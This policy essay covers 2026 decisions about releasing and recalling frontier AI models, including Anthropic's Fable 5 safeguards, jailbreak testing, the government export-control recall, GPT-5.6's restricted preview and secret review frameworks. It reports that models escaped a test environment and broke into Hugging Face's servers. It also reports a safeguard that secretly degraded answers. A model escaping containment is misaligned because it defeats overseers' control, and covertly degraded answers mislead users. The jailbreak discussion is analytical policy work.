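The model Anthropic released in June was, if anything, more dangerous than Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from the public in April. Anthropic reports in the system card that Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88 per cent of attempts on the Firefox test, compared with 71 per cent for Mythos Preview and 9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable public model. The argument for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended almost entirely on its safeguards.

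The most important of these were classifiers that work in two stages. A probe of the model's internal activity screens every exchange, and a second AI system examines any exchange the probe flags and helps decide whether to block it. If the exchange is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. Someone who asks Fable 5 for help with hacking should therefore get roughly what an Opus customer gets.

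Anthropic wants Fable 5 to block the riskiest security requests, including exploit development, which it had only monitored among Glasswing partners. It wants the model to help with plainly defensive work, such as fixing a known bug. Other requests are low-risk but could help either attackers or defenders, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic would prefer to allow most of these, but it deliberately blocks a large fraction.

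Anthropic calls this overblocking a safety margin. An attacker who slightly fools the classifiers should get only material from within the margin, which is probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted that customers would find it frustrating. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the classifiers together triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that staff could look for attacks spread over many requests.

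At launch, one safeguard made Fable 5 give worse answers, without telling users, when they asked for help building frontier language models. Researchers objected, and the next day Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its other safeguards made it refuse some of their test prompts or pass them to Opus 4.8.

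### The tests before launch

Anthropic distinguishes between a narrow jailbreak, which gets the model to do one particular forbidden thing, and a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of them. Before launch it asked several groups to look for both:

| Tester | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, the UK government's testing body | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | Partial success within days; still testing at launch |
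| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two narrow jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | No jailbreaks in 2,000 submissions |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5 per cent of simple hacking tasks, against 57 per cent with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing firm | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One method that produced a Firefox exploit; no universal jailbreak |

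At launch, Anthropic emphasised that an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The system card gives reasons to discount this result. Most of the attempts were on Opus 4.8, and participants could not fully automate their attacks or go back a step after a block, though a real attacker might do both.

AISI's result is more informative, because its experts attacked the actual product with methods of their own choosing. Within a few hours they got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but couldn't reliably get it through a whole one, and were working on changes that might achieve that. AISI warned against measuring the safeguards' strength by these times, since its staff had spent much of the period adapting their methods to longer tasks.

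Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect. It argued that attackers would find only narrow jailbreaks, or would have to spend so much time on a universal one that Anthropic could detect and stop them before they used it widely.

The release does well on three of Eddy's four questions. Anthropic identified evidence on both sides, including AISI's partial success, analysed what different jailbreaks would give an attacker, and published its reasons on the day of the release. The fourth question, whether the evidence justified the release, is less clear. The evidence showed that Fable 5's safeguards were much stronger than those of earlier models, but not how long they would last against a skilled and patient attacker. The testers best placed to find out had not finished. Customers already had Opus 4.8 and would have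 lost little by waiting another fortnight. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could", and it accepted overly broad safeguards in order to release sooner.

Readers could also use the published reasons to work out in advance which discoveries would undermine the argument for the release, because Anthropic had predicted that people would find narrow jailbreaks.

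### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. A source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who raised concerns about Anthropic's models with senior officials that week (reprinted in Arab News as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*).

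Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) includes conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told reporters that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details.

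At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

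Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called applying export controls to AI models and to providing access to them unprecedented.

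Lutnick cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick applied the order to all foreign nationals, not only to users from the listed countries, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

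The essay also doubts that using Fable 5 counts as an export. The regulations treat a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer, and never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The department could reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers in bulk, a danger Anthropic itself has often warned about. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

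### What the jailbreak unlocked

The Amazon researchers' prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it tested less capable models on the same flaws. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. Every model it tested, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

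If these results are right, the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. That is a strong argument against an emergency recall, but Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its announcement does not name the flaws, so readers cannot repeat the comparison. The results also cover only what the researchers had got the model to do. Somebody might have been able to push the same technique further, though Anthropic said the technique had exposed no ability unique to the Mythos models.

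Anthropic's description of the finding also changed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, mentions only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". The account of 30 June mentions the exploit code, and in it Anthropic calls the behaviour routine defensive work. This is a generous description, because under Anthropic's own guidelines Fable 5 should block exploit development. Still, code that a small public model can write is unlikely to have made the world much more dangerous.

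### The government's stated reasons

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, gave the fullest public explanation. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return as soon as possible. Fortune (2026) reported that he denied that the order was connected to an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

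In another article, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had told officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same, but officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. In these statements, officials did not explain what the dangerous abilities were or why they rejected the comparison with other models.

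In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

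The government may have had better evidence than it disclosed, and it had a sound reason to keep some evidence secret, since anyone who reads a full description of a jailbreak can try it. But officials could have explained much without describing the technique. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what standards and evidence thresholds the department had applied, who had done the technical evaluations, whether other public models had the same ability, and what would lead the department to lift the order.

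### Evidence for a recall

Recalling a model is a policy in Eddy's sense, just as releasing one is, because a single decision applies to every user. The recall does badly on his four questions. Officials had identified one piece of evidence, the Amazon report, but Anthropic said the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Kessler said the government had analysed the risks, but outsiders could not check this. Lutnick sent the order without a rationale.

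The order was also a poor match for the danger officials described. Lutnick restricted access by nationality, but a jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, Americans could have kept using the jailbreak. He also included Mythos 5, whose users had no need for a jailbreak because their version already lacked the hacking safeguards. Concern about foreign access to powerful hacking tools might have been a reason to restrict Mythos 5, but that separate concern would have needed its own evidence. The order's breadth makes more sense as a way to pressure Anthropic to fix Fable 5, as Sacks suggested, than as a response to a measured risk.

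Anthropic's own standard was too demanding in one respect. The company objected that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, but safeguards are meant to prevent harm, so a regulator who waits for it acts too late. The evidence for a recall should instead show that the reasons for the release no longer hold. A universal jailbreak that attackers could use with little effort would show this, as would a narrow one that gave them an ability no other public model provided. Another narrow jailbreak of little value would not, because Anthropic had expected some when it decided to release the model.

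By that test, the published evidence did not justify the recall. Officials could answer that Anthropic should never have tolerated narrow jailbreaks, but that is an objection to the release itself, and to be consistent they would have had to treat other companies' models the same way. Anthropic said that doing so would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It has a commercial reason to say so, but Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also considers a jailbreak-proof model unattainable in practice.

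### Acting first and explaining later

The best defence of the government is that it could not wait. Attackers can share a serious jailbreak within hours, and a company can restore a withdrawn model more easily than a hospital can recover stolen records. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials see a 10 per cent chance that a jailbreak unlocks everything a model can do, that attackers would then cause $500 million of damage a day, and that a shutdown costs users $20 million a day. The expected damage of $50 million a day exceeds the cost of the shutdown, so officials should act at once, even though the jailbreak will probably turn out to be minor.

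Such a decision needs an early review. With the same figures, if three days of testing reduce the chance to 1 per cent, the expected damage falls to $5 million a day, and the shutdown costs more than it saves. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Anthropic said it had found on the first day that other public models could discover the same flaws. The government could have checked this claim quickly.

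The FDA's emergency rule for unapproved drugs already works this way, since a doctor can start treatment after a telephone call but must send the paperwork within 15 working days. On the same timetable, the Commerce Department would have had to provide a written account of its evidence by early July. At the hearing later that month, Kessler still described the evaluation only in general terms.

A delay in explaining also affects other developers, who need to know what might lead them to lose their own models. At the hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal complained of ad hoc enforcement. Kessler replied to another member that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the president's executive order of 2 June. Companies that fear an unexplained order may cooperate more, but they will not know from the order which risks to reduce.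 Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and asks for a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

### The return on 1 July

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and he exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement. On 30 June it removed the remaining controls. Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of the Glasswing partners.

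In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. That figure does not show how well the classifier stops variations on the technique, which an attacker would try next. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifier more often blocked harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but it did not say how much more often.

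The repair may have added little safety. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If Anthropic's tests were right, the classifier gave programmers more false alarms and only moved the same work to a different model. But the tests may have missed a real weakness that the classifier fixed, in which case the government was right to insist on it.

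According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, and Kessler named it as the body responsible for assessing models. If its researchers thought the original safeguards were that strong, either the order did not rest on their view or they changed their minds after further testing. But the quotation comes from Anthropic, and strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

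As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to any model that advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, before release. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes, to provide computing power and staff for joint research, and to have a team watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock. Early testing would be the most useful of these measures, because officials could raise objections before hundreds of millions of people had the model. But it would not necessarily have prevented the June dispute, since Anthropic said the US government had already taken part in testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

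The return had a better rationale than the recall, but most of it came from Anthropic. The company identified the jailbreak technique, tested a fix, acknowledged its drawbacks and published the results. The government made the decision to lift the order, and in his letter of 26 June Lutnick stated a conclusion about safeguards for Mythos 5 without giving the criteria behind it. The evidence justified the return if officials wanted one jailbreak fixed, but a classifier for a single technique could not have reassured them if they feared the spread of Mythos-level abilities more generally.

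Anthropic reported that it narrowed the biology classifiers in August so that they blocked many fewer harmless requests. For the next version, Fable 5.1, it reported fewer false alarms about hacking than Fable 5 had at launch, and no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

"Critical" comes from a scale that Anthropic began to draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners after the recall. Companies and officials had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was, so they could disagree about the Amazon finding without being able to say exactly where they differed. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale uses four criteria:

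| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works at the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | Anyone can find it online |

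The assessor adds the scores to get a level from 0 to 4: informational, low, medium, high or critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor may then raise the level, for instance if there is no quick fix or attackers could combine the jailbreak with another, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is informational, however broad or easy it is.

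Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before then would have been serious, but one that gets a model to find it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

By Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon finding would probably score zero too, so the first criterion of the company's proposed scale repeats its own side of the argument. The criterion is still sensible, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers already have can do little extra harm. But if researchers demonstrate a new technique only on easy tasks, it will score as harmless until somebody tries it on difficult ones. The comparison with existing tools also becomes more lenient over time, because every powerful new model raises the baseline for judging the next jailbreak.

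The draft also does not specify when to recall a model. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures immediately once it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, but it does not say at what severity level it would take a model offline. A government that adopted the scale would have to choose that level, decide who confirms the score while the company and officials disagree, and set a deadline for reviewing the decision.

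## GPT-5.6 and the unpublished US review of new models

Ten days before the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary review of powerful new AI models. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready before the review was finished, and in late June officials asked the company to give it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI released it to the public about two weeks later. The administration completed its review framework by the start of August and has refused to publish it.

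### Executive Order 14409

The president's order of 2 June, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop classified benchmarks of how well a model can hack and decide at what point a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials. The order mentions only hacking ability here, so a model that was poor at hacking but gave expert help with biological weapons would apparently fall outside it.

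The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days end when the model is released to these partners, though news reports often say they end with public release. The order sets no limit on how long the public may wait after the partners get the model. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

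Under one clause, the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority, and the order cites none. A developer can therefore legally decline to take part. But after the Fable 5 recall, every developer knew that the Commerce Department might use export controls against a model that worried it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a think tank essay published two weeks after the recall, called the result a de facto and involuntary system of preapproval.

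The order has one clear merit under Eddy's rule because it requires officials to set a threshold in advance instead of arguing about each model as it arrives. But developers may not be able to see the threshold. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that developers have little ability to challenge a decision that a model is covered, because the record is classified and no standard is defined.

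### From a closed preview to a public launch

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, asked the company to limit the release. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. An unnamed source told Axios that the offices made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of OpenAI's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

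The preview began on Friday 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI published a system card and a summary of its evidence, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the same day. Sol, the strongest of the three versions, roughly matched Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI also tested Sol on Firefox and on Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser. Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, but it did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's voluntary policy on severe risks.

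OpenAI reported that it had tested the safeguards by running automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. It said outside experts were still attacking the model during the preview. The hours measure effort and do not show how well the safeguards held.

This evidence gives some support for a short delay. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public in April because of similar abilities, and OpenAI's customers could keep using GPT-5.5. The evidence doesn't show why about 20 companies should have the model, why these 20, or what officials needed to learn before anyone else could have it.

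OpenAI's reasons do not fit together well. Its post attributed the "phased release" partly to the model's greater abilities and to uncertainty about what tests can capture. But the post also said that OpenAI was limiting the preview at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that Altman called the request "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. If he was right about the plan, OpenAI had judged its evidence good enough for a broad release, and its post was partly justifying the government's decision.

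On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI the "green light" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had done further tests, and OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Outsiders learned little about what those 13 days achieved. Administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). But according to Nextgov's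 *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026), it was unclear whether OpenAI had changed the models themselves, and the company did not reply when asked. If the talks fixed a serious weakness, they are the best argument for the government's review, but outsiders can't tell whether they did without a published account.

### Who approved the customers

OpenAI described GPT-5.6's first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that the government had approved them, and that OpenAI had not expected officials to clear each customer. According to The Information, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", which is closer to Axios' account than to OpenAI's public description.

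The White House denied having this power. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. But Fortune reported that OpenAI had said it received a green light.

A list of government records, produced four months later in a lawsuit, supports Altman's memo. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the list includes messages telling AI companies which partners were cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest message is dated 25 June, the day before the preview. Officials had taken the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. It therefore seems that companies proposed customers and officials replied with the ones they accepted. If that happened with GPT-5.6, OpenAI's word "shared" was accurate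 but omitted the officials' reply. However, the list does not name the model, and the messages may concern Mythos 5, since Anthropic was negotiating partners' access to it that same week.

Who chose the 20 companies matters because whoever makes a deployment decision should be able to justify it. If OpenAI chose them, it needed evidence that they would use the model properly and keep it secure. If officials could remove a company from the list, they needed evidence against that company, and the company had some claim to hear that evidence.

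### A framework for participants only

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework had been complete by the deadline (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). The next day, officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and some smaller ones (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Three sources said the administration did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

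Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights are not released, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several parts of the administration review it.

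During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees can use it only in limited ways. These restrictions would address the danger that a model causes harm before its release, which a rule about release misses. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally, including an unreleased one, escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

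The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That is a large gap, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The evidence before release therefore matters even more than it did for Fable 5. Some of the strongest open-weight models come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which might not volunteer for an American review in any case.

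### The lawsuit over the records

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed Freedom of Information Act requests for the framework with four agencies. It sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks disclosure of the rules, the participants, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

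The first release, in mid-September, ran to 132 pages. Officials had redacted nearly all of them, and the AI critic Gary Marcus found little beyond the names of two White House technology officials (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny gives the contents of the accompanying list:

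| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential advice within government |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

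The national security exemption protects only properly classified information. In August, a White House official had defended the secrecy by saying that a document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Either officials later classified all or part of the framework, or the remark was careless. The government also pointed to the draft order as its record on legal authority. That draft dates from nine days before the president signed Executive Order 14409. The signed order cites no specific statute.

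The refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and no ruling or release had been reported by early December. Congress may apply pressure instead. After the Democrats' victories in the November elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) told the law firm's clients to expect more congressional oversight and prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress.

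### The arguments for and against secrecy

The government's best argument is for keeping the benchmarks secret. Testers need to give a model a realistic attack to find out whether it can carry out a dangerous one. If the test uses flaws that nobody has repaired, publishing it reveals those flaws to criminals. Hostile governments could also learn from a published threshold which abilities the NSA finds hardest to defend against, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because tests related to national security could contain classified information.

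There is also a case for hiding the partners' names, because thieves who want a restricted model could use them to choose which companies to attack. This is a real concern after outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor. These reasons justify withholding test questions, some results and customer lists, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding seven pages on how a voluntary review works. Officials could black out any sensitive threshold in those pages, but they say they cannot separate any part for release.

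More than two dozen organisations on the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and that a company denied early access cannot find out why. Outside researchers also cannot tell whether the government tests for the kind of behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. Protect Democracy contrasts this secrecy with the response to the break-in, on which OpenAI and independent investigators published detailed reports within about six weeks. The comparison is partly fair, because although a report on a past attack is safer to publish than a test still in use, the framework is not a test.

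Secrecy may also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) complains that the big developers have read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. Nolan reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. She also reports the opposite argument, that a company outside the framework faces fewer obstacles and can use the time to catch up. GPT-5.6's public launch slipped by only 13 days, a small disadvantage for OpenAI if officials' approval reassures its customers.

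Early access is a more serious source of advantage, as a critic of Project Glasswing had already argued. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines an administration that gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and denies it to the Democrats. It has no evidence that anything like this has happened. But if officials misused the list, the people they left out would have no way to find out.

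### Whether a secret rationale can satisfy Eddy's rule

The framework is a policy in Eddy's sense, so it needs a written rationale, and a secret one can serve part of the purpose. Officials who have to write down their evidence may notice that it is thin. Their successors can compare cases, and a judge or congressional committee with the right clearance can read the document.

An unpublished review cannot do everything Eddy asked for, because he wanted the people affected by a policy to be able to judge it. Outsiders are the most likely to find an error that all the reviewers have missed, and they have little reason to accept a conclusion they cannot examine. The 1994 evaluation of bone marrow transplants was right, but it could not persuade outsiders because it was not published.

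The public does not know whether a rationale exists in this case. The government's list of records contains a set of rules, a draft order and messages about partners, but no analysis of the evidence. The omission proves little, because Protect Democracy's narrowed request did not ask for evaluations of particular models.

A public summary could supply much of what is missing without giving away the tests. The FDA already divides its files on unapproved drugs in this way, publishing its criteria but not the companies' data. The same division could work for AI models:

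| Part of the record | Danger in publishing it | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Attackers could use them, and developers could train on them | The kinds of attack tested and the number of tests |
| Threshold | It could reveal weak points in US defences | A description in words of what a covered model can do |
| Results | They could show which attacks work | Whether the model crossed the threshold, and how it compares with public models |
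| Trusted partners | Thieves would know whom to target | How many there are, their industries and the criteria for choosing them |
| Procedure and legal authority | Little | The full text |

A summary for GPT-5.6 might have read like this, though the results here are invented: "The model completed 12 of 40 classified attacks, compared with 11 for Mythos Preview and four for the best public model. Testers found two ways past its safeguards, so officials asked OpenAI to limit the release until it had closed both, which it did by 7 July." From a few sentences like these, readers could have learned why the release was restricted and when the restriction should end, and checked whether officials treated the next model with similar results the same way.

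They would still have to take the figures on trust. Officials under political pressure could publish a summary that the classified results did not support, so someone independent has to compare the summary with the results. The order leaves room for this by allowing agencies to share assessments with researchers as well as developers. If outsiders with clearance checked each summary and could disagree publicly, the review would come close to meeting Eddy's rule. A summary that nobody outside the administration had checked would be better than none, but it would only partly complete the fourth of Eddy's steps, a rationale that others can test.

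### Proposals for a federal law

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to put the review of frontier models into law. None had passed by early December 2026.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, is the most developed proposal. Its sponsors include Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reports. Under the bill's text, in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), government-licensed private auditors would assess the largest developers' safety frameworks, how they govern and monitor risk, and whether they reduce the dangers they find to an acceptable level. The bill targets catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in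 property damage.

Auditors of this kind could read a company's confidential files, so they might solve the problem of secret evidence. They would also examine how a company makes decisions in general, while the White House framework deals with one model at a time. Such auditors might have noticed in 2025 that OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although that harm would probably fall outside the bill's definition. But a company with sound procedures can still misjudge a particular model, and auditors who depend on developers for their income have a reason to be lenient. The threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if the licensing agency checks the auditors' work.

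The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly. It proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Such a law would have applied to the recall of Fable 5. The think tank describes the FRONTIER Act and another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems.

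Other proposals rely less on review before release. In October a House Democrat drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan to address catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over evidence, but only after someone has been hurt.

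A bipartisan House draft from June would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. Some states already require reports, so whether the public would learn more depends on how much the federal law made developers disclose.

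## Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU that require reports on new models

The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union that require reports on new models are public, unlike the White House's review framework. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. All three states require large developers to publish a summary of their evidence about catastrophic risk, but not to argue that the evidence justifies the release. The EU's Code of Practice does call for that argument, but developers send it to regulators and have to publish a summary at most.

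### California's transparency report

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, draws on their report. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, because it relies on transparency to make developers behave safely.

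The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model below that threshold. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definition.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any generally applicable restrictions on its use, and a way to contact the company. These items mostly describe the product and provide little evidence about its safety.

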